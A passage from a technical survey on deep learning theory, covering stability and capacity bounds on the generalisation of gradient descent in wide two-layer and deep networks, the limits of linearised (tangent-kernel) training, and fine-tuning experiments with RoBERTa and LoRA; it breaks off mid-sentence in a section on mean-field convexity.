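With $G = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the generalisation gap is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and at most 0.2 after ten, whatever the number of parameters.

Longer training lowers the training loss but raises this bound. Hardt and colleagues balance the two effects and show that, with a suitable step size, the expected test loss after $n$ steps exceeds the lowest possible training loss by at most $\sqrt3\,DG/\sqrt n$, where $D$ is the distance from the start to a minimiser. With more passes and smaller steps, the factor $\sqrt3$ falls towards $\sqrt2$. If the loss is $\mu$-strongly convex and the parameters are confined to a ball, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most $2G^2/(\mu n)$ however long training lasts. This result covers random-features models with a ridge penalty, but the bound is much cruder than the exact error formulas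 for those models.

### How negative curvature separates them

Without convexity, smoothness alone allows each step to multiply the distance by up to $1 + \eta\beta$, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by using step sizes of order $c/t$ for some constant $c$. The bound on the gap is then of order $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$, but the first million step sizes sum to only about $14c$. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, point out that with such small steps the known convergence rates no longer guarantee a low training loss.

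The exponential growth also does not occur in practice. In experiments from 2015, Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of image and language networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly.

Richards and Rabbat (2021), in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*, replaced $\beta$ in the exponential with the size of the negative curvature. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $-\epsilon$, a small step multiplies the distance by at most $1 + \eta\epsilon$. With full gradient descent, the replaced example adds at most $2\eta G/n$ to the distance at each step, so after $T$ steps the distance is at most

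$$\frac{2G}{n\epsilon}\Big((1+\eta\epsilon)^T - 1\Big) \le \frac{2G\eta T}{n}\,e^{\epsilon\eta T}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$, smoothness alone allows a growth factor of $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$. If the negative curvature is at most $\epsilon = 0.01$, as in the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, the bound is only 1.7 times the convex one. With 100 neurons and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about 2,100 times as large as the convex one.

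### The price of negative curvature in width

For two-layer networks with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, a smooth nonlinearity and a loss with bounded slope, Richards and Rabbat show that $\epsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The exponential therefore stays bounded if the width is of order $(\eta T)^2$, ignoring dependence on the input dimension. Bounding the test loss itself requires more width, because the negative curvature adds an error of order $\epsilon\eta T$ to the bound on the training loss. With $\eta T = \sqrt n$, the total error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ if some best network lies near the start and the width is of order $n^2$, which is about 100 million neurons for 10,000 examples.

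Mean-field scaling does not avoid this, because the larger steps it requires cancel the reduction in negative curvature, as they did in the wide linear network.

The squared loss is harder to handle because its slope grows with the error. Richards and Kuzborskij prove that the negative curvature between two runs is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ times their distance, or $1/\sqrt m$ if they are less than 1 apart. The runs can be no further apart than order $\sqrt{\eta T}$, so the exponent is at most of order $\eta T\sqrt{\eta T/m}$, which stays bounded at a width of order $(\eta T)^3$. To bound the training loss as well, they need a width of order $(\eta T)^5$. The expected test loss is then at most

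$$\Big(1 + C\,\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big)\Big)\;\mathbb{E}\,\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}(\theta) + C'\,\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big\}$$

for constants $C$ and $C'$. If $\eta T = n$ and the labels have no noise, the test loss is of order $1/n$ times the squared distance from the start to the nearest exact fit.

The bound also covers noisy labels if training stops early. If $\eta T$ grows more slowly than $n$ and the distance from the initial weights to a best network stays fixed, the test loss tends to the noise level, the lowest value any model can reach. The width condition already requires early stopping. Ignoring constants, the bound covers a network with 10,000 neurons only up to $\eta T \approx 6$.

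*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) reduced the required width to order $(\eta T)^3$ and extended the result to stochastic gradient descent. It used the fact that the two runs are at most of order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/n$ apart, which for $\eta T = 100$ and 10,000 examples is 0.1 instead of 10. For a network with 10,000 neurons, the result then covers training up to $\eta T \approx 22$.

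### Curvature that vanishes with the loss

These widths grow with the training time because the proofs allow the same negative curvature at every step. For the logistic loss this is too pessimistic, because the negative curvature scales with the slope of the loss, which is never larger than the loss itself. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, therefore obtain

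$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big) \ge -\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\sqrt m}$$

for two-layer networks with fixed output weights, inputs of length at most 1 and $|\sigma''| \le 1$. They call this self-bounded weak convexity.

One gradient step now multiplies the distance between two runs by at most about $1 + 2\eta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)/\sqrt m$, so the total expansion depends on the sum of the losses over training. An inequality like the reference-point one in the previous section bounds $\eta\sum_t\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ by a multiple of $D^2$, where $D$ is now the distance from the start to a point with low loss. The total expansion is then at most $e^{cD^2/\sqrt m}$ for some constant $c$, and a width of order $D^4$ keeps it bounded. The one-step bound still needs justification, because the Hessian between the two runs depends on the loss at points that neither run visits.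 This loss can be controlled because, on a short enough segment, it is provably at most a constant times the loss at the endpoint with the higher loss.

If the linearised model separates the classes with NTK margin $\gamma$, a distance $D$ of order $\log T/\gamma$ is enough. Suppose that no initial output exceeds $C_0$ in size and that $|\sigma'| \le 1$. The theorem then gives

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{24\,(2C_0+\ln T)^2}{\gamma^2 n} \quad\text{if}\quad m \ge \frac{4096\,(2C_0+\ln T)^4}{\gamma^4}.$$

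The training loss falls as $1/(\gamma^2T)$, up to logarithmic factors, so $n$ steps give a test loss of order $1/(\gamma^2n)$. This matches the best known rate for convex logistic regression on separable data.

The constants make the bound weak. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $C_0 = 1$ and a million examples and steps, the bound on the gap is 0.6, only slightly below the logistic loss of 0.69 for a model that always outputs zero. The required width is about 2.6 trillion neurons.

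### Bounding the capacity of the network

The other route considers how many different functions training could have produced, rather than individual examples. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions measures how well its members can match random signs $s_i = \pm1$. It is the largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i s_if(x_i)$ over functions $f$ in the set, averaged over the signs. For a loss that changes no faster than the output, the gap is at most about twice this number.

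Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For a linear model with features $\Phi$ whose parameters move at most a distance $B$ from the start, the largest average product of these signs and the changes in the model's outputs on $n$ inputs is $\frac Bn\|\sum_i s_i\Phi(x_i)\|$. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this value over the signs. In a wide two-layer ReLU network with inputs of length 1 and fixed output weights, the gradient features have a squared length of about ½, so the complexity is at most about $B/\sqrt{2n}$, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

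Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the linearised model to calculate $B$ as well. If $K$ is the infinite-width kernel matrix, the smallest parameter change that fits the labels $y$ has length $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$. They prove that the network's weights travel about this far, so that the test loss after long training is at most about

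$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}},$$

for losses between 0 and 1. Anyone can calculate this before training. The width must be a large polynomial in $n$ and in $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$.

The formula distinguishes learnable labels from random ones. If the labels are a linear function $v^\top x$ with $\|v\| = 1$, their theorem gives $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y} \le 3$, so the bound is at most 0.042 for 10,000 examples. For random labels of $\pm1$, the average of $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of $K$. The eigenvalues add up to $n/2$, so this sum is at least $2n$, and the root mean square of the bound is at least 2 for any $n$. In their 2019 experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula's value rose with the share of random labels and closely followed the test error.

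Richards and Kuzborskij later pointed out that label noise stops the bound from shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. By the same calculation, noise with standard deviation 0.1 keeps the bound above about 0.2 for any $n$. A network trained to fit every label also fits the noise, and this analysis does not include early stopping.

### Deep classifiers, in numbers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, carried the capacity route to networks with $L$ trained ReLU layers and the logistic loss. Earlier capacity bounds for deep ReLU networks shrank only like $1/\sqrt n$. They reach $1/n$ because the logistic loss is smooth. For such losses the gap is, up to logarithms, at most of order

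$$\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}\,\mathcal{R} + \mathcal{R}^2,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity. When the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is close to zero, only $\mathcal{R}^2$ remains. With NTK margin $\gamma$, the average test loss over training is then of order $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$. For the training loss alone, a width of order $L^{16}/\gamma^8$ is enough.

For three layers and $\gamma = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, $L^{16}/\gamma^8$ is about $4\times10^{15}$ neurons per layer, or about a trillion times the weight matrix's width of 4,096 in the LoRA example. The bound on the test loss is $72{,}900/n$, which is about 1.5 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues give this width when they compare their rate with earlier work, but their theorem on the test loss multiplies it by $n^3d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, the result is about $10^{33}$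 neurons per layer.

Their experiment suggests that the width condition is an artefact of the proof. They trained a two-layer network with 128 neurons on the noisy data from the previous section, whose margin is of order $1/d$. The test error was about $0.15\,d^2/n$, which has the predicted form. But the problem was tiny, and the runs that varied $n$ used only six input dimensions.

| Result | Network and loss | Main assumption | Width, up to constants and logarithms | Guarantee |
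|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Rabbat | Two layers, smooth; loss with bounded slope | A best network near the start | $n^2$ | Excess test loss $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Two layers, smooth; squared loss | An exact fit at distance $D$ | $(\eta T)^5$ | Test loss $D^2/(\eta T)$ for $\eta T \le n$ |
| Lei and colleagues | Two layers, smooth; squared loss | A best network near the start | $(\eta T)^3$ | Excess test loss $1/\sqrt n$ at $\eta T = \sqrt n$ |
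| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Two layers, smooth; logistic loss | NTK margin $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^4$ | Gap $1/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Arora and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU; trained with squared loss | Invertible kernel matrix | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda$ | Test loss $\sqrt{2y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$ |
| Li and colleagues | $L$ layers, ReLU; logistic loss | NTK margin $\gamma$ | $n^3d\,L^{16}/\gamma^8$ | Test loss $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$ |

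### Is the margin realistic?

The NTK margin assumption says that some direction $w$ of length 1 satisfies $y_i\nabla f(\theta_0;x_i)^\top w \ge \gamma$ for every training example. It is weaker than assuming that the kernel matrix is invertible. If $K$ is now the kernel matrix at the start, the parameter change that fits the labels exactly has length $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, and scaling it to length 1 gives a margin of

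$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}}.$$

This implies that $1/(\gamma^2n)$ is at most $y^\top K^{-1}y/n$, which is half the square of Arora and colleagues' bound. Both approaches therefore measure, in similar ways, how far the linearised model has to move to get the labels right.

The margin has to hold on almost every dataset that could be drawn, and $\gamma$ must not shrink much as $n$ grows. If one input appears with both labels, there is no positive margin. For completely random labels, Ji and Telgarsky's upper limit of $1/\sqrt{20n}$ on the margin makes $1/(\gamma^2n)$ at least 20, so the bound is rightly useless. The bound may also be useless for real datasets with some mislabelled examples, even when a trained network does well on new data.

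Assuming an invertible kernel matrix causes a different problem when the input dimension $d$ is fixed. As data is added, some inputs lie ever closer together, so their rows of the matrix become nearly equal. Li and colleagues cite a proof that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as $n$ grows. This also undermines generalisation bounds based on the PL condition, which are of order $1/(\mu n)$. For sub-Gaussian inputs (roughly, inputs without heavy tails), Richards and Kuzborskij give the PL constant $\mu$, the smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$, as of order $d/n$. The bound is then of order $1/d$, which does not improve with more data.

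### Kinks and distance from the start

The stability proofs above need a smooth nonlinearity, because a kink acts like unlimited negative curvature. For example, suppose one ReLU neuron with weight $w$, input 1 and target 1 is trained with the squared loss and $\eta = 0.1$. A step from $w = 0.001$ raises the weight by almost 0.1, but a step from $w = -0.001$ leaves it unchanged because the gradient is zero. Two runs that started 0.002 apart are then 0.102 apart. Taheri and Thrampoulidis allow smooth substitutes such as the softplus, but Richards and Kuzborskij also assume that the nonlinearity is bounded, which limits them to functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

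Both papers present their stability arguments as an alternative to the tangent kernel, and their proofs indeed never compare the network with a kernel machine. Their width conditions nevertheless keep the network close to its linearised model. Taheri and Thrampoulidis require $\sqrt m \ge 64D^2$ and show that the weights stay within $4D$ of the start. Since no second derivative of the output exceeds $1/\sqrt m$, the output and its linear approximation can differ by at most

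$$\frac12\cdot\frac{(4D)^2}{\sqrt m} \le \frac18$$

on any input of length at most 1, at any time during training. For comparison, reaching a training loss of $10^{-6}$ takes scores of about 14. Under the $(\eta T)^5$ condition of Richards and Kuzborskij, the weights move at most of order $\sqrt{\eta T}$, so the difference is of order $(\eta T)^{-3/2}$ or smaller. Their guarantees therefore cover only networks whose predictions a linear model with fixed features could nearly reproduce.

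## What do networks that behave like linear models fail to learn?

A linearised model can output only a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of features that are set before training begins. Training changes the weights but not the features. Theorems from 2019 show how much this limits performance on simple targets, and later experiments compare real networks with their linearised versions on images and text. Fixed features hurt performance a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others, depending mainly on how well they suit the task.

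### Features chosen before the data

Models that use random features can fail to learn even a linear target. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, consider the target $w_*^\top x$, where $w_*$ has length 1 and $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates. A model that trains its own weight vector learns this target easily by convex optimisation. A model that can only combine $m \le d/2$ random features $w_j^\top x$, whose directions do not depend on $w_*$, has a squared error of at least ¼ for any output weights, except with a probability that is exponentially small in $d$. This is because its combined weight vector lies in a random subspace of dimension $m$, which captures on average at most half of the squared length of $w_*$.

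A linearised network also has features for its inner weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this can make the network's kernel richer than a random-features model's, but that the network's features are still fixed.

### A single ReLU neuron

For a nonlinear target the cost can be exponential. Yehudai and Shamir take as their target one ReLU neuron, $\sigma(w_*^\top x + b_*)$, again with Gaussian inputs. The model is $\sum_{j=1}^m \theta_j\phi_j(x)$, and its features $\phi_j$ can be almost anything, including deep networks with random weights, kernels evaluated at the training inputs, or the gradient features of a linearised ReLU network. The theorem requires three things:

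- The dimension $d$ is larger than some constant.
- The distribution of the features does not depend on the target neuron.
- The root mean square of each feature is at most $e^{c_2 d}$ for a constant $c_2 > 0$.

There is then a neuron with $\|w_*\| = d^3$ and $|b_*| \le 6d^4+1$ that is hard to fit. With probability at least $1 - m e^{-c_3 d}$, any combination of the features that fits it with a mean squared error below a small constant (the paper gives $\frac1{50}$) satisfies

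$$m\cdot\max_j|\theta_j| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{c_3 d}}{200\,d^4}.$$

The model therefore needs exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. If the features first multiply the input by a random matrix, as a randomly initialised network does, this holds for every $w_*$ of this length.

The proof uses a zigzag function $\psi$ that moves back and forth between $-1$ and $1$, with period 4, over a range of about $12d^2$. Applied to $w^\top x$ with $\|w\| = d$, it gives a wave in the direction of $w$. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions whose waves are almost uncorrelated with one another, and a fixed function can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. For a random direction, the correlation of any fixed feature with the wave is therefore exponentially small. If no output weight is larger than $U$, the mean squared error of the model on the wave is at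 least

$$\tfrac16 - 2mU e^{-c_3 d},$$

because the mean square of the wave itself is at least $\frac16$. This error stays close to $\frac16$ unless $mU$ is exponentially large.

The wave is also a sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons with different offsets. If the features could fit each of these neurons accurately with moderate weights, adding up the fits would reproduce the wave. There must therefore be at least one neuron that the features cannot fit this way.

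The errors of thousands of fits accumulate when the fits are added together, so the argument only rules out very accurate fits. This is why the target neuron has such large weights. Rescaling the neuron's weights to length 1 turns the error of $\frac1{50}$ into $1/(50d^6)$, which is $2\times10^{-14}$ for $d = 100$. The theorem does not settle whether fixed features can learn most of a neuron.

Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the other condition in their result, on the size of the weights, can be removed. They contrast the result with proofs that gradient methods learn single ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs. Those proofs usually leave out the offset $b_*$, but Yehudai and Shamir do not expect the offset to be a real obstacle.

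### The polynomial staircase

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculated how much of a target function a model with fixed features can learn. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the input dimension $d$ goes to infinity. They split the target $f_*$ into its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most $\ell$ and a remainder $f_{>\ell}$.

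Suppose a random-features model has between $d^{\ell+\delta}$ and $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$ neurons for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Even with unlimited data and the best output weights, its squared error is $\|f_{>\ell}\|^2$, up to a vanishing fraction of $\|f_*\|^2$. The model fits the part of the target with polynomial degree at most $\ell$ and learns nothing about the rest. As neurons are added, the error therefore falls in steps, one for each polynomial degree.

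| Model | Quantity between $d^{\ell+\delta}$ and $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$ | Highest degree it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Neurons, with unlimited data | $\ell$ |
| Network linearised in its inner weights | Neurons, with unlimited data | $\ell+1$ |
| Kernel machine with a rotation-invariant kernel | Training examples, with unlimited width | $\ell$ |

The linearised network reaches one degree higher because it has $d$ parameters per neuron. With equal numbers of parameters, the first two models reach the same degree. The lower bounds hold for all common nonlinear functions. Fitting every polynomial up to the stated degree also requires a nonlinear function with a component of each degree. The plain ReLU has no components of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on.

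The steps come at powers of $d$ because there are about $d^k/k!$ monomials of degree $k$. For $d = 100$ there are 5,050 of degree 2 and 171,700 of degree 3. Random features with no preferred direction need to cover all of them, even if the target uses only one.

The result about examples follows from the result about neurons, because a kernel machine is a random-features model whose inner weight vectors are the training inputs. It predicts with $\sum_i \alpha_i h(x_i^\top x/d)$, so the number of examples $n$ takes the place of the number of neurons $m$. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights is rotation-invariant at any depth, so depth does not help a lazy network of this kind. To do better than a constant on the target $x_1^3 - 3x_1$, which depends on a single coordinate, such a network needs about $d^3$ examples, or a million for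 $d = 100$.

The same limits are much milder for a single ReLU neuron with unit weights and no offset. In high dimension, the best linear approximation misses 27% of the neuron's variance, the best quadratic one 3.3%, and the best one of degree 4 only 1.4%. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, a suitable kernel machine therefore captures almost 97% of the variance. Reducing the error below 3.3% takes about $d^4$ examples, which is 100 million for $d = 100$. Together with the theorem of Yehudai and Shamir, this suggests that fixed features can learn a rough version of a neuron with modest resources but need far more to learn it accurately.

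Training the features removes this limitation. Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite a theorem about a one-neuron network trained on noisy outputs of another neuron, with a smooth, bounded, strictly increasing nonlinear function such as the sigmoid. If the number of examples $n$ is at least a constant times $d\log d$, the squared loss has a single minimiser and gradient descent finds it, even though the loss is generally not convex in the weights. The excess test error is then at most of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$.

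One neuron learns this target from about $d\log d$ examples, but as we add neurons with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the network approaches a kernel machine that cannot fully learn the target from $d^k$ examples for any fixed $k$. The scaling causes this failure, which the mean-field limit avoids.

All of these lower bounds assume inputs spread evenly in every direction. Real images and text are far from uniform on a sphere, so the theorems alone do not determine how well a lazy network does on them. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the data lie near a lower-dimensional subspace, the subspace's dimension may matter instead of $d$.

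### Convolutional networks made lazy

Chizat and colleagues tested this on image classification in 2019 by training VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. As in their theorems, they set the initial output to zero and scaled the model up, using factors $\alpha$ between 1 and $10^7$. As $\alpha$ grew, the test accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off, as expected if the network had become its own linearisation.

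They then widened VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and a residual network by a factor of 7, and trained each with cross-entropy at $\alpha = 1$ and at $\alpha = 10^7$.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide residual network, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide residual network, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
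| Fixed random features, from earlier work | – | 84.2% |

Limited features explain only part of the gap of about 30 points. The linearised models have far more parameters than examples, so they should be able to fit the training data, but they classified only 55% to 61% of it correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, in which tiny eigenvalues of the tangent kernel slow training. Although the loss was convex, gradient descent did not get near its minimum in the time available. They also cite a linearised convolutional network that reached 77.4% with an architecture designed to avoid this problem. The best fixed-feature models in this comparison were therefore 5 to 13 points behind the standard networks.

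Conditioning does not explain the results on a smaller problem, in which a network with 50 neurons learned from 1,000 outputs of a three-neuron network with 100-dimensional inputs. The larger network's test loss rose with the size of its starting weights until it matched that of the linearised model, even when training was stopped at the best moment. With small starting weights, its neurons moved towards the directions of the three target neurons.

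### Networks against their own kernels

Whether a kernel beats a network at a single dataset size can depend on the details of training, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how fast the test error falls as data is added. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses, using up to hundreds of thousands of synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10. The network, its linearisation at initialisation and its infinite-width kernel used the same scaling and optimiser, so all three would agree at infinite width. For all three, the error fell roughly like $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training images.

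| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |

If these trends continue, the network's relative advantage therefore grows without limit as the amount of data increases. The network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 when Vyas and colleagues changed the width from 16 to 1,024 channels, used a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower, or replaced stochastic gradients with full-batch gradients. The learning rates were below the threshold at which the linearised model diverges, so the advantage did not depend on a catapult.

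With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a second task, recognising whether a house number was odd or even, where the network could be widened to 4,096 channels with 1,000 training images.

Tangent kernels taken from trained networks were better when the networks had seen more data, and they improved during most of training. A kernel frozen after the network had trained on a fixed number of images did not match the network's exponent, so a short phase of feature learning followed by convex training would not have been enough here.

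*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) directly measured the distance from the lazy regime, using a condition that guarantees fast training with natural gradient descent, a method that rescales each step using the curvature of the problem. The condition allows the matrix of output gradients to change by at most $\sqrt\lambda/6$ as the weights move a distance of $3\|f_0-y\|/\sqrt\lambda$ in any direction, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix.

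A two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples violated this condition at every width tested, up to ten million neurons. Networks with three and five layers were further from meeting it. For a wide residual network on 400 images from CIFAR-10, the measured change was many orders of magnitude too large to meet the condition, and it grew with more images. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these networks may still train well, though the near-linear theory does not explain why.

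More recent work gives similar evidence for attention, the core mechanism of today's language models. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that, for a simplified form of attention, the distance from the tangent kernel grows with width instead of shrinking.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives a likely reason for the networks' advantage. In the feature-learning regime, the kernel moves towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the data needed if the starting kernel suits the task badly. This helps much less if the starting kernel already suits the task.

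### Where fixed features are good enough

With very little data, a network may not be able to learn better features than it started with. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, note that with only a few examples, the tangent kernel has outperformed both the corresponding network and random forests, a strong method for small datasets. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe earlier experiments in which tangent kernels did worse than networks on standard tasks but did well on datasets of a few hundred examples.

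Pretraining is the more important case, because a pretrained network starts with good features. Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning such a network on a small task is lazy. They compared ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, with kernel regression using the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. The table shows some results for 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

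| Task | Fine-tuning | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues counted 12 of the 14 tasks as ones where the kernel came close to fine-tuning. This shows that the gradient features were good enough, but fine-tuning may still have changed them. They therefore also checked whether the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Eight tasks passed consistently. They chose the thresholds by hand, and these are loose, since half of the improvement is far from a close match.

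The kernel came much closer to fine-tuning when the task was turned into a fill-in-the-blank question, such as by adding "It was" and letting the model choose between "great" and "terrible", than when a new output layer was attached. The paper's theory explains this by assuming that a sufficiently wide pretrained model already solves the task when it is phrased this way, so the initial errors are small and the weights hardly need to move. This agrees with the scale criterion of Chizat and colleagues, in which a small initial error also makes training lazy. The kernel did worst on tasks with uninformative or ungrammatical prompts.

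Malladi and colleagues extend the argument to LoRA, which adds a low-rank update $BA$ to the weights. At initialization $A = 0$ and $B$ is random, so to first order only changes to $A$ affect the output. LoRA's tangent features are therefore random projections of the tangent features of full fine-tuning, and they approximately preserve the kernel if the rank is large enough. The argument explains LoRA only where full fine-tuning is also lazy.

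In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to make LoRA fine-tuning lazy by adding a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the pretrained weights. They measured how much the outputs of the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base differed from those of its linearised version.

| Task and penalty | Distance moved | Difference from the linearised outputs | Accuracy |
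|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA), $\lambda = 0$ | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA, $\lambda = 50$ | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| Sentiment (SST-2), $\lambda = 0$ | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |

Moderate penalties kept the weights much closer to their starting values without a clear loss of accuracy, but did far less to make the model linear. On CoLA, $\lambda = 10$ cut this distance by 64% but the difference between the network's outputs and the linear model's by only 24%. On SST-2, weak penalties increased the difference in outputs. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models together, but their figures support this only for fairly strong penalties. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the difference that grows with training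 time. The theorem covers squared loss with plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and a different optimiser.

They also tested whether they could use the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would go. From a kernel matrix on only 32 examples, they computed the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to each). It tended to be higher for tasks with lower accuracy, but it had little predictive value within a task. On Yelp restaurant reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which layers they trained, while accuracy stayed at 88.2%.

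Linearised fine-tuning is also a useful method in its own right. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists methods that use it to protect private data, learn tasks one after another and combine models fine-tuned for different tasks. However, most measurements of laziness come from small models and simple classification tasks, so they are weak evidence of how today's largest models behave during long training on hard problems.

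### What convexity in the weights costs

A model keeps every convex loss convex in its weights only if its output is affine in those weights, which means its gradient features $\nabla f$ are the same at every parameter setting. Training can then only choose from a set of functions fixed before it begins, and the lower bounds above apply to that set however well the optimiser works. If the features can change at all, some convex loss is not convex in the weights.

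For networks in between, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights control both the negative curvature of the loss and the movement of the features. Widening a network with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling shrinks these derivatives, so the loss becomes closer to convex and the features change less for a given movement of the weights. Such a network can still learn features if its weights move very far, but near-convexity guarantees little over long distances.

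Pretraining does not remove this trade-off, because it finds good features for a nearly convex fine-tuning problem by training on a non-convex loss. Proofs that gradient descent learns features cannot rely on convexity, and usually make strong assumptions about the data instead. The single-neuron theorem, for example, assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that a neuron of the same kind generates the labels. According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), theorists have a complete account of training and generalisation for networks that act as fixed kernels, but no comparable tools for networks that learn features.

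## Can training be convex in something other than the weights?

Training is convex in the weights for every convex loss only if the network combines features chosen before training. But the training problem of a two-layer network becomes convex if, instead of using its weights, we describe the network by the distribution of its neurons or by which training examples each neuron responds to. Both descriptions allow feature learning. However, gradient descent still updates the weights, and some convex problems are too hard for any known algorithm.

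### Mixing neurons instead of averaging weights

With the mean-field factor $1/m$, the output of a two-layer network is an average over its neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \phi(w_j; x) = \int \phi(w; x)\,d\mu(w).$$

Here $w_j$ contains all the weights of neuron $j$, including its output weight, and $\phi(w_j; x)$ is that neuron's contribution. The distribution $\mu$ assigns probability $1/m$ to each $w_j$. The output is linear in $\mu$ even when $\phi$ is nonlinear, so any loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $\mu$. Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, credit this idea to a 2005 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and a 2017 paper by Francis Bach.

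In the two-weight model $abx$ from earlier, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both fit the target 1, but their average, $(0,0)$, does not. If one wide network has every neuron at $(1,1)$ and another has every neuron at $(-1,-1)$, mixing their distributions equally gives a network with half of its neurons at each point. Its output is still 1, so its loss is zero.

A mixture of two networks with $m$ neurons each can need $2m$ neurons, so training is convex in $\mu$ only if the width is unlimited. This makes $\mu$ an infinite-dimensional variable.

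### Why gradient descent does not mix

Gradient descent cannot swap one neuron for a distant one, because each step only moves neurons a short way. To see what this misses, let

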